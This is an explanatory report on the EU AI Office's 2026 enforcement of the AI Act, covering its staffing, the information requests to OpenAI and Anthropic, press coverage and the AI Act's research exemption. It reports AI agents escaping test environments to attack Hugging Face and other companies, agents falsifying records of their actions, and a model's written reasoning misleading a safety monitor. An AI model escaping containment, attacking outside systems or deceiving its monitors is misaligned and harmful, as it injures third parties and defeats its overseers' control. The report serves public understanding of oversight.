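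The large companies publicly describe themselves as cooperative. Tom Gordon, OpenAI's vice president of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told The Next Web in August that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on the AI Act. Google said it was dedicated to meeting all applicable rules. These statements are compatible with the official's complaint, since a company can meet with regulators often and still withhold documents.

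Mätzler also describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the letters show that the office now expects providers to have finished their preparations. They should have worked out whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, written the documentation and appointed an EU representative. They should also have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with its three chapters.

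### How many people work on enforcement

In June 2026, Virkkunen gave staffing figures for the AI Office in a reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

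Most of the office does other work. It has six units, according to the European Commission, which also cover subjects such as robotics, innovation policy and AI in health care. The two that matter most for model providers are the AI safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. Together they employed 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the safety unit had just over 40 of these, roughly 30 worked on regulation and compliance.

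Politis adds that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027 and had begun advertising for candidates. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) seems to describe the same expansion as a new team of 38 people that the EU "rolled out" on 31 July. If these are the same posts, most of the team had not arrived when the August letters went out. Politis is more specific, because it distinguishes existing staff from vacancies.

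With 40 more people, the two units would have about 111, well short of the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for 2030. The real gap is probably larger, because the regulation unit also does work unrelated to such models.

The office has had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that it attracted some strong technical staff for the safety unit, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. But the office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. It did not appoint a head of AI safety until December 2025, about a year and a half after the office was created, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital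 policy.

The post of scientific adviser stayed empty until the summer of 2026, when Alessandro Abate took it. Abate studies how to verify and control systems that use AI, including how to check whether a system stays within set limits. The European Commission says he will support the office's scientific work on models, including their testing and evaluation. The Commission announced his appointment just as enforcement began, so he had little time to prepare.

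### How outsiders can report a problem

A small office depends heavily on what others tell it. Besides questioning companies, the AI Office can learn about possible breaches through three reporting channels:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models | Possible breaches of the AI Act |
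| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches by the model's provider |

The office promises to keep the information confidential. McNeil reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during an investigation.

The whistleblower tool suits cases like OpenAI's, where staff saw agents misusing the package server weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who sees something similar can tell the AI Office without waiting for the company to file a report.

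The victim of a break-in has a less obvious way to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) allows complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to reduce systemic risks. But only a company that builds an AI system on a general-purpose model can use this channel. The general complaint tool is open to everyone but covers AI systems, not models. A hacked company that is not the developer's customer could still write to the office, but neither channel seems designed for such a complaint.

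### The talks about access to Mythos

The EU's difficulty getting access to Anthropic's Mythos model shows how little the AI Office could do before August. The model's implications for cybersecurity alarmed European politicians in the spring, but Anthropic agreed to share it only in June, after the EU had sought access for months. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access.

Members of the European Parliament discussed Mythos in the internal market committee on 6 May. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, they warned that the EU lacked a sufficient legal framework for the security risks of such models and asked the Commission to act urgently. The AI Act already required providers to assess and reduce these risks, but the Commission could not yet enforce that duty. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen said that providers would have to comply with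 information requests and, where necessary, give access to their models from August.

Pisonero Hernández writes that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. ENISA supports the Commission but does not enforce the AI Act. Access could help European experts find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers use them. To check whether Anthropic had evaluated and secured the model properly, the AI Office would also need the company's test results and internal records.

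Companies have a reason to treat the two kinds of access differently. Kroet reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred to have the UK AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. The institute can publish an embarrassing result, as it did with Mythos 5 in August, but it cannot fine a developer. Anything a company shows the AI Office might later become evidence against that company.

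The Commission also presented a cybersecurity plan in July, under which the AI Office would work with specialised evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reach the EU market. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, said the plan provided "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. An agreed procedure could spare the EU another months-long negotiation for each new model. The office could still use its power under Article 92 if a company refused.

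### Pressure from the United States

The US government can also affect whether Europeans get access to American models. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had cut access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order. Three days later, Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful new models (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

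A future US order could forbid a company to share a model that the AI Office wants to test. The company would then have to choose between disobeying its own government and risking a fine in the EU. The AI Act has no rule for resolving such a conflict.

Trade is the other source of pressure. In July, President Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google under the Digital Markets Act, which the AI Office does not enforce. According to McNeil, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros within about a week that month. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would add another American company to the list. The AI Office is also less insulated from such threats than an independent agency would be, because it is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade for the EU.

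The US government does not object to testing advanced models as such. Wright reports that White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 4 August to review a voluntary scheme under which developers can submit a model to the government up to 30 days before its release. The main difference between the US and EU approaches is that the EU can compel a company to cooperate and fine it if it refuses.

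There is no public evidence that the tariff threat changed what the AI Office did. The office sent its first letters about a month later, some of them to American companies. In a LinkedIn post that weekend, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies comply.

The letters' mild heading and the Commission's silence about the recipients could reflect caution towards Washington, but they also fit the preference for dialogue that the office had described before enforcement began. Requests for information are a weak test of political pressure because they place little burden on the companies. A large fine or a restriction on an American model would give Trump a much stronger reason to carry out his threat.

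## The October 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen told the European Newsroom, a network of news agencies, that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The Commission had sent the letters in August but until then had not said who received them. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German financial news service dpa-AFX, named the two American companies the same day, and Euronews did so on 14 October.

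Between those dates, Virkkunen also gave two speeches and an interview to Reuters. Her statements are the main public evidence of what the AI Office asked, because neither the Commission nor the companies have published the letters.

### The interviews of 9 October

dpa's text, which Inside IT printed on 12 October, describes the demand as binding. The heading of the August letters, by contrast, called them "simple" requests, so dpa may have been describing a second, stricter letter. It may also just have meant that Article 91 of the AI Act obliges companies to answer any request, whatever its heading.

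Some people in the industry had warned that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Virkkunen said in the interview that such statements could be marketing, but that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. She said the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, but that powerful models might later fall into the hands of terrorists or help people develop biological weapons.

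Keeping dangerous systems off the market would have done little to prevent the summer's break-ins. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI never meant to sell the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Reuters interviewed Virkkunen the same day, and Dunya News published the article as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). She confirmed that the Commission had also written to Chinese companies and said she was assessing the responses to the August requests. Reuters nevertheless wrote that the Commission had not identified the companies it contacted. Perhaps only dpa asked her about OpenAI and Anthropic by name.

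Reuters and dpa also report different maximum fines. Reuters gives 7% of yearly turnover, which is the Act's limit for banned practices such as social scoring. The limit for model providers is 3%, as dpa reports.

### The Scientific Panel's special meeting

Also on 9 October, Virkkunen opened a special meeting of the AI Office's Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission, the meeting dealt with loss of control, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. The experts did not meet in person, since the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on 23 November as the panel's first in person.

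Monitorability is how reliably a person or software can work out what a model is doing and why. A monitor can look at the commands an agent runs and at the reasoning it writes before each step. The summer's incidents showed problems with both. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of the record of their actions, and the written reasoning of Mythos 5 would probably have misled Anthropic's monitoring system into treating a real attack as simulated. A company can therefore monitor every test and still miss an attack. To judge a monitor, the AI Office would need to know how often the monitor catches attacks the company already knows about.

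Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build a more capable system, which then does more of the work on the next one. If this shortens development each time, new models arrive faster and faster. For example, if the first generation takes 12 months to build and each generation cuts the time for the next by a quarter, the following three would take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5.

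That would be hard for a regulator to keep up with. The AI Office sent its first letters on 24 August, and Virkkunen was still assessing the replies 46 days later. The loop would also run largely inside the companies, on models that nobody outside can buy, and the AI Act's reach is most disputed for such internal use.

Several panel members already knew the incidents well. Hjalmar Wijk was one of the three outside investigators who studied OpenAI's agents on the company's premises. Maarten Herbosch co-wrote the article arguing that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, is also listed as a member. The Commission has not said which members attended.

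Euronews reported what worried the experts. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a detailed summary of that report on a website that tracks incidents involving AI agents, lists three concerns:

- Leading developers are investing in ever more powerful models while their cybersecurity and safety practices are inadequate.
- Many incidents may go unreported.
- More capable models tend to drift further from the objectives their developers designed them for.

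Good evidence supports the concern about unreported incidents. Anthropic overlooked its four cases for up to seven months, and outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki.

The evidence on drift is more mixed. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, so training can apparently reduce the problem between versions.

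The Commission's short description of the meeting does not mention a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning to the AI Office.

### The Dublin speech and the Euronews report

Virkkunen's next speech was on 14 October at the International AI Summit in Dublin, which opened a month of events on AI innovation during Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union. Digital Watch's *Dublin International AI Summit to spotlight Europe’s AI ambitions* gives the summit's theme as using AI to "revolutionise Europe's competitiveness". Virkkunen said that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules and had sent requests for information, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She added that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, in almost the same words she had used on LinkedIn around the start of September.

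Bot Mutiny writes that she disclosed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in this speech. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) links to the text of the speech and notes that it names no companies. The names came from the dpa interview and a Euronews article published the same morning.

The article went beyond what Virkkunen had said on the record. It connected the requests to the summer's break-ins and reported that the AI Office had sent them after judging the documents both companies had already provided voluntarily insufficient.

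The documents could have been accurate but "insufficient" because they left out something the office needed, such as the agents' full records. The word does not imply that the office had found a breach of the Act. If a company sends the same documents again in reply to a formal request, it can be fined if they are misleading, whereas those fines do not cover documents that a company volunteers.

On the same day, the US Federal Trade Commission sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The commission, which is the US consumer protection agency, had confirmed in September that it was investigating AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Its demands make it harder to portray the EU requests as hostility towards American companies, since an American authority was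 asking the same two companies about similar events.

### What the AI Office asked

Virkkunen gave the most detail in her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel. According to Constantin, she said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. The first was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These are probably the same three topics, since they also match what she told Euractiv in August.

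The Commission has not published the legal basis for each question, so the table matches the topics to the duties in Article 55 based on their wording.

| Topic | What Virkkunen has described | Closest duties in Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and how companies prevent theft of a model by people or AI | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure; assessing and reducing systemic risks |
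| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with outside recommendations | Evaluating the model by state-of-the-art methods |
| Monitoring of use | How the company follows what happens with a model after its release | Tracking and reporting serious incidents; assessing and reducing systemic risks |

The security question about closed environments is the most closely related to the summer's incidents, in which such environments failed. Virkkunen's August description had focused on theft instead. The question also makes Wright's second-hand account of the letters more credible, since he had written that the AI Office asked what staff do when a model escapes.

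The cybersecurity duty may cover OpenAI's case. Its agents took control of the company's own package server before and after they attacked Hugging Face, and they later broke into OpenAI's research systems. The Commission could call this a failure to protect the model's infrastructure, although OpenAI could object that Article 55 mentions only physical infrastructure. The argument does not work for Anthropic, whose models got out through a connection that was open by mistake and attacked other people's systems. For Anthropic, the Commission would have to rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, which expressly includes risks from a model's development.

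Asking how models run today also does not establish how they ran in July. Both companies could answer by describing the controls they introduced after the incidents. Those answers could help prevent another escape, but to decide whether the companies broke the law in the summer, the office would need to ask about the earlier arrangements and who knew about their weaknesses.

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. But giving them access also creates risk, as the open connection in Irregular's test environments showed. Letting many outsiders test a model with its safeguards switched off creates more places from which it could escape. A good answer would have to explain how many evaluators have access and who checks their systems.

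The question about recommendations could reveal more. If an organisation such as METR recommends a change and the developer rejects it, the AI Office can ask why. The explanation would then be on record if a similar incident happened later.

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so the duty to report depends on monitoring. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. To find this weakness, the AI Office would have to ask how staff respond to alerts as well as how the company monitors use. If the letters cover only use after release, as Virkkunen's August description suggested, OpenAI could leave out what its own agents did during tests.

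### August letters or new ones

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received new letters in October or Virkkunen only named them as recipients of the August letters. Bloomberg's December report, which Stanciuc summarises, dates requests about the breaches to October, but no Commission document or on-the-record statement confirms this date.

Virkkunen's remarks point mostly to the August requests. She was describing the office's first requests, sent on 24 August, to the panel, and the topics were the ones she had given Euractiv that month. The Chinese recipients also fit the earlier letters. She told Reuters that the Commission had written to Chinese companies in the August round, and she mentioned Chinese companies to dpa alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission would have had no obvious reason to send Chinese companies a letter solely about the American companies' break-ins.

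Other evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests after the August round. The Commission had left some providers out of that round because it was already in close dialogue with them, and the two companies may have been among those left out. If so, they must have received their requests between late August and 9 October.

The voluntary documents that Euronews mentions could help to date the requests, but it is unclear which documents they were. The companies published their most detailed accounts after the letters of 24 August, OpenAI on 26 August and Anthropic on 31 August and 9 September. If the office judged those accounts insufficient, its requests came after the August letters. But both companies had also told the Commission about their incidents in July and promised to send more. If the office meant that earlier material, it could have judged it in time for the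 August letters.

Both dates could be right if the office sent the companies two letters, one with general questions in August and one with specific questions about the breaches in October. This would explain Bloomberg's date, dpa's description of the demand as binding, and Virkkunen's references to the first requests. The three topics in her speeches probably come from the August round, and a separate October letter about the breaches is possible but unconfirmed.

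The date of the requests affects what the companies had to explain. On 24 August, the AI Office could not have asked Anthropic about its September decision to withdraw part of its explanation for the first three cases. It probably would not have asked about the fourth case either, which Anthropic discovered in August and disclosed on 9 September. In October, it could have asked about both, and could have asked OpenAI about the German wiki and RubyGems incidents, which became public in September.

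The companies have not clarified this. Neither commented in the Euronews report, according to Bot Mutiny. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies.

### Virkkunen's claim that the existing rules are enough

In her interviews, Virkkunen said the EU did not need new rules for rogue agents, which act outside their developers' control. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) quotes her as saying that Europe is "well equipped" for the safety and security of very capable models because the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle" of these models. Some technology companies had complained that the Act was already outdated, but she told Reuters that legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring.

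Article 55 of the Act names no particular technology, so it applies without amendment to agents that work in groups or leave messages for one another on a server. The Commission can add detail through the Code of Practice, its guidelines and its requests. Virkkunen said regulators were already advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to set aside for it. That guidance could help with her concern that competition leads companies to test too little.

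However, those requirements had applied to OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2025 and did not prevent the break-ins. Virkkunen could reply that nobody could enforce them until August 2026, so the summer's incidents are not evidence against rules backed by fines. A fairer test would be whether the companies' precautions improve under enforcement. Both companies had announced stricter controls by the end of August, but they began these changes before the AI Office sent its first letters, so the requests cannot have caused them.

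Virkkunen's claim about the whole life cycle is more disputed. The Code of Practice supports it, because the reporting commitment applies throughout a model's life, but several lawyers read the research exemption as excluding tests before release. Even if the lawyers are right, the AI Office can still ask how a company secures and monitors a model on sale, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have much less power to demand answers about a prototype the developer never intended to sell.

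## How European media described the requests

In mid-October 2026, one outlet correctly told German readers that the Commission was demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Another wrongly reported that the Commission had opened official proceedings against the companies. Several other outlets wrote that the EU was "investigating" them, which is correct in the everyday sense of the word but not in the legal one.

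### Two original reports

Most of the coverage is based on two pieces of original reporting. The first was Henna Virkkunen's interview on 9 October. The German news agency dpa reported it under a headline meaning "Brussels demands info from OpenAI and Anthropic". The regional papers *Rhein-Zeitung* and *Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen* and the web portal freenet carried dpa-AFX's headline the same day. In the summary below it, the Commission "warns, admonishes and has questions", and the incidents could have "consequences" for some technology companies. On 12 October the Swiss trade site Inside IT published a version from the Swiss agency Keystone-SDA that credits dpa.

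The second was Luca Bertuzzi's article for Euronews on 14 October. He had his own source, an anonymous Commission official, and added that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. The headline called the matter a "first enforcement test" for the EU's AI rules, and the summary began, "The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic". The Portuguese edition followed within an hour. Its headline, *Regras da UE sobre IA enfrentam primeiro teste* (2026), mentions a first test but neither enforcement nor an investigation.

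Two outlets then covered the investigation, naming Euronews as their source. Punto Informatico published *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* in Italy on 15 October, and The Next Web published Constantin's article on 17 October. She put "Euronews reports" in the headline, wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified the report, and compared it with the text of Virkkunen's speeches.

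Golem, a German technology news site, presented the requests in the strongest terms. The blog post *#naendlich #eu #openai #antrophic* (aimo_admin, 2026) linked to Golem's article on 14 October. The article's web address translates as "Against Anthropic and OpenAI: EU opens official proceedings over Hugging Face hack". News sites usually build these addresses from the headline, so this is good evidence of how Golem presented the story that day. It does not show where Golem got the information or how the article described the procedure.

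By the next day, the claim that the Commission had opened formal proceedings had also appeared in *EU ermittelt* (2026), a blog post by the German IT firm ctsd. According to ctsd, the Commission did so because the voluntary documents were insufficient, a detail Euronews had reported. ctsd may have combined the two articles or copied a third that had already combined them.

In *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article for the German magazine Hardwareluxx, Stegmüller wrote more cautiously that the AI Office was demanding detailed information about security incidents during cybersecurity tests.

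| Date in October | Outlet | Language | Wording | Stage it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | dpa-AFX | German | *fordert Infos* (demands info) | Request for information |
| 12 | Inside IT | German | *will Klarheit* (wants clarity), *verbindlich aufgefordert* (told to answer, with binding force) | Request that the companies must answer |
| 14 | Euronews | English | "is investigating" | Inquiry under way, formal stage unclear |
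| 14 | Euronews | Portuguese | *enfrentam primeiro teste* (face first test) | None in particular |
| 14 | Golem | German | *leitet offizielles Verfahren ein* (opens official proceedings) | Formal proceedings |
| 15 | Punto Informatico | Italian | *avvia indagine* (opens an investigation), then *ha chiesto informazioni* (has asked for information) | A newly opened case in the headline, a request in the summary |
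| 15 | ctsd | German | *ermittelt* (investigates), then *leitet ein formelles Verfahren ein* (opens formal proceedings) | Formal proceedings |
| By 15 | Stegmüller, Hardwareluxx | German | *fordert Auskünfte* (demands information) | Request for information |
| 17 | Constantin, The Next Web | English | "investigates", attributed to Euronews | Inquiry under way, formal stage unclear |

The number of outlets that mentioned an investigation is weak evidence that there was one, because Punto Informatico and The Next Web both relied on Euronews and neither cited a second source.

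### Two meanings of "investigation"

A regulator that finds two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and then demands more information is conducting an investigation in the everyday sense of trying to find out what happened. The Commission's procedural regulation also uses "investigation" for steps taken before formal proceedings.

In news about EU enforcement, however, "investigation" often means formal proceedings in which the Commission considers fining a named company. Stanciuc used it this way in December, when she wrote that the Commission was "preparing formal investigations" into OpenAI and Anthropic. No such proceedings were open in October. In December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

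The Commission would have gained little from denying proceedings that the two companies would probably have known about, although it had some reason to play down a case it might be about to open. The statement is also compatible with the everyday meaning of "investigation", because a regulator assessing replies is still trying to find out what happened.

How well "investigating", in its everyday sense, describes the AI Office's requests depends on which letters OpenAI and Anthropic received. If they received only the August letters, which went to more than 30 companies, the word is an exaggeration. It fits much better if the office sent them separate letters about the break-ins. Bloomberg's sources described questions about the break-ins, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations based in the EU.

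The two original reports also described the requests differently. The dpa text that Inside IT printed treated the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as part of the larger round, which also dealt with possible copyright infringements. Euronews connected them directly to the two companies' incidents. Journalists who relied on Euronews therefore had reason to write of an investigation into the break-ins, while those who relied on dpa had little reason to do so.

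Punto Informatico used "opens an investigation" in its headline, while the Euronews summary it was based on used "is investigating". The headline was less accurate because opening an investigation is a decision made at a particular time, and there is no evidence that the Commission had made one. Euronews's wording does not imply an official beginning.

The same change occurs within a Russian article of 29 October, Открытые системы's *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (2026). The headline describes the Commission as investigating, and the first sentence describes it as beginning an investigation. Golem's German phrase is even harder to read loosely, because *ein Verfahren einleiten* is the usual expression for starting legal proceedings.

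### What readers could have wrongly believed

The Commission was still collecting information, but Golem's headline, read alone, suggested that it was already considering a fine and that the companies would next have to defend themselves against its preliminary findings. A blogger who linked to the article tagged it "#naendlich", from the German for "at last", and apparently took it as news of overdue enforcement.

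Even the most exaggerated reports did not claim that the Commission had found either company at fault or fined it. Readers might still have assumed this, since many people take the opening of a case as a sign of guilt. That would have been a mistake even if Golem had been right, because the Commission can open proceedings and later close them without a fine.

Golem's headline was also misleading about Anthropic. It linked both companies to the Hugging Face hack, but only OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Stegmüller's headline could give the same false impression, although it described the legal step correctly.

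ctsd made a much larger mistake about the incident. It traced the proceedings to a security breach at Hugging Face in June 2024, in which access tokens were compromised. In this version, OpenAI and Anthropic had merely developed models used by some of the applications on the affected part of the platform. That breach took place before the AI Act entered into force and two years before OpenAI's agents attacked the site. ctsd published the post under the heading of compliance, so some of its readers were probably looking for guidance for their own companies.

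Punto Informatico overstated what Virkkunen had announced in Dublin. It wrote that she had confirmed the start of an investigation into both companies, but she named no companies there, and the passage of her speech that Constantin quotes refers only to requests for information. Punto Informatico also wrote that the AI Office had sent the requests on the advice of the Scientific Panel. The panel's special meeting can hardly have prompted them, because Virkkunen told dpa about the requests on the day of the meeting.

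Euronews' sentence about the EU investigating the companies is also the preview text shown when someone shares the article on social media, so many people may have seen little else. In the full article, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

The careful reports could instead leave readers thinking that the letters themselves carried no legal risk. Inside IT gave the correct maximum fine, but its only example was a fine for inadequate safety precautions. A company can also be fined for giving a misleading answer. The word "demands" does suggest that a company must answer, but not what happens if it answers badly.

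Reuters made the largest error about fines, giving the maximum as 7% of turnover instead of 3%. Based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $915 million instead of $392 million. The error was unrelated to the use of the word "investigation".

### The case for the looser wording

Journalists had good reasons to think that the Commission was doing more than routine paperwork, and "asks for information" could seem too mild. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He also said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

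Even the dpa text described roughly what most people would call an investigation. Inside IT reported in its version that the AI Office had been checking since August whether companies controlled large models well enough to stop the models from launching cyberattacks on their own.

News outlets also use "investigate" loosely in other contexts. In June, Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models* reported on the US order that had made Anthropic cut off access to two of its models. "Investigates" there meant "looks into", since the Commission was only assessing the order's practical effects and could not open a case against the US government under the AI Act.

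The December reports that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings also support Euronews's wording to some extent. Readers told in October that the EU was investigating the companies had a better idea of where the matter might lead than readers told only about a list of questions. But the Commission could have been satisfied with the answers and stopped there, so the wording did not become more accurate just because proceedings later became likely.

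On balance, "is investigating" was defensible in an article that explained what the AI Office had done, as Euronews' did, but it was a poor choice for a summary that people would read on its own. "Has demanded information from" would have been only slightly longer and would have made clear what stage the AI Office had reached. Bot Mutiny, using the same Euronews article as its source, made this clear on 19 October by putting "information requests" in its headline and noting that Euronews had reported requests and "not findings".

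Other journalists also chose words that fit the stage of the process. On 31 July, when the Commission did not yet have enforcement powers, Foo's Reuters headline described the EU as "in talks" with the two companies. Euractiv's French headline about the August letters used *demande* ("asks").

The looser wording is most confusing for people who follow a story over several months. In early September, The Brussels Times reported that the EU had launched an investigation after OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) also said the Commission was "investigating further". In October, Golem reported official proceedings. In December, *Laut Bloomberg* (Seyfferth, 2026) told German readers that the EU was planning proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers who had believed Golem's headline would have thought those proceedings had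 opened two months earlier.

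## Whether the AI Act covers these incidents

The Commission can fine OpenAI or Anthropic over the break-ins themselves only if the AI Act covered what the companies were doing, and lawyers disagree about that. Both companies were testing models, and Article 2(8) exempts testing done before a provider places a model on the market. The answer matters to other developers too. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's 18 September disclosure that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

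### The research exemption

Under Article 2(8), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before one of two events:

- The provider places the system or model on the market, meaning that it first makes it available on the EU market.
- The provider puts a system into service, meaning that it supplies the system for first use, either to a customer or for its own use in the EU.

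The Act uses the term "putting into service" only for AI systems, so a model normally comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny quotes him as adding that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. He thinks it would be a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

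This argument relies on how EU product law works. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a company supplies something. If a prototype car breaks through a test track's fence and hits a house, its maker may owe damages but has not supplied the car to anyone.

Other parts of the Act support Scannell. Recital 25, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research (copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu), so a company can rely on the exemption while developing something to sell. Under recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider has placed the models on the market.

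Legislators could also have mentioned unreleased models explicitly. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which, unlike the Act, explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

Still, "very clearly" is too strong. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described doubts about the development phase and the limits of the research exclusion in April 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Pistillo calls the treatment of internal models an open question, and Gori says opinions differ on what the AI Office can do about a model during testing.

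### Models built only for science

Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exclusion still applies after the company starts using the model. It cannot apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos 5, because they are commercial models. It might apply to OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's internal research model.

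The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or improves how a company makes it.

Pistillo suggests that in AI, science would include training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw, and building a model to learn how neural networks compute. Research that makes models more capable or improves the training process would be product-oriented.

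OpenAI's prototype fits the scientific category poorly. Its agents took a test whose results OpenAI uses to choose safeguards for its products, and the test conditions turned out to be uncontrolled. OpenAI could reply that it had intended to control them. Pistillo also doubts that scale is a reliable criterion, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and its work is plainly scientific.

The prototype's purpose is therefore the better guide. If OpenAI built it partly to produce training data or methods for commercial models, science was not its "sole purpose". METR and Redwood Research did not examine why OpenAI built it, but the AI Office could ask the company.

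### Whether an escape is real-world testing

The last sentence of Article 2(8) limits the exemption: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Read literally, this seems to describe tests in which agents attacked real companies. It fits Anthropic's cases especially well, because those tests had an open internet connection throughout, whereas OpenAI's agents first had to break out.

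However, the phrase has a technical meaning. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, to gather data and check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Another of the Act's recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, presents this as a scheme for high-risk systems. The limit on the exemption thus seems to concern planned trials, such as trying out recruitment software on real applicants, which have little in common with an accident in a hacking test.

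Even if a court accepted the literal reading, the Commission would still have to show that the model was a general-purpose model with systemic risk, because Article 55 applies to providers of such models.

### An escape that affects the EU market

An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a broader theory. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

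Euronews reported that the attack on Hugging Face had affected customers in the EU. The Commission may not have had firm evidence of this, since Bloomberg's sources said in December that it had asked the companies whether the breaches had hit any EU-based organisations.

The Act's text also gives the theory little support, because no article treats affecting the EU market as placing a model on it. Under Article 3(10), a provider makes a model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI supplied nothing to the company.

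Article 2(1)(c) comes closest to the official's idea. It covers providers outside the EU when someone uses the output of their AI system in the EU. But a company harmed by an agent is not using the agent's output, and the provision concerns systems, not models, which Article 55 covers.

An escaped model, like an escaped virus, can do damage whether or not anyone sells it, which is why a regulator would want to act. But laboratories that handle dangerous viruses follow safety rules written for laboratories, and the AI Act has no similar rules for models that a company never intends to release.

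### Duties over a model's whole lifecycle

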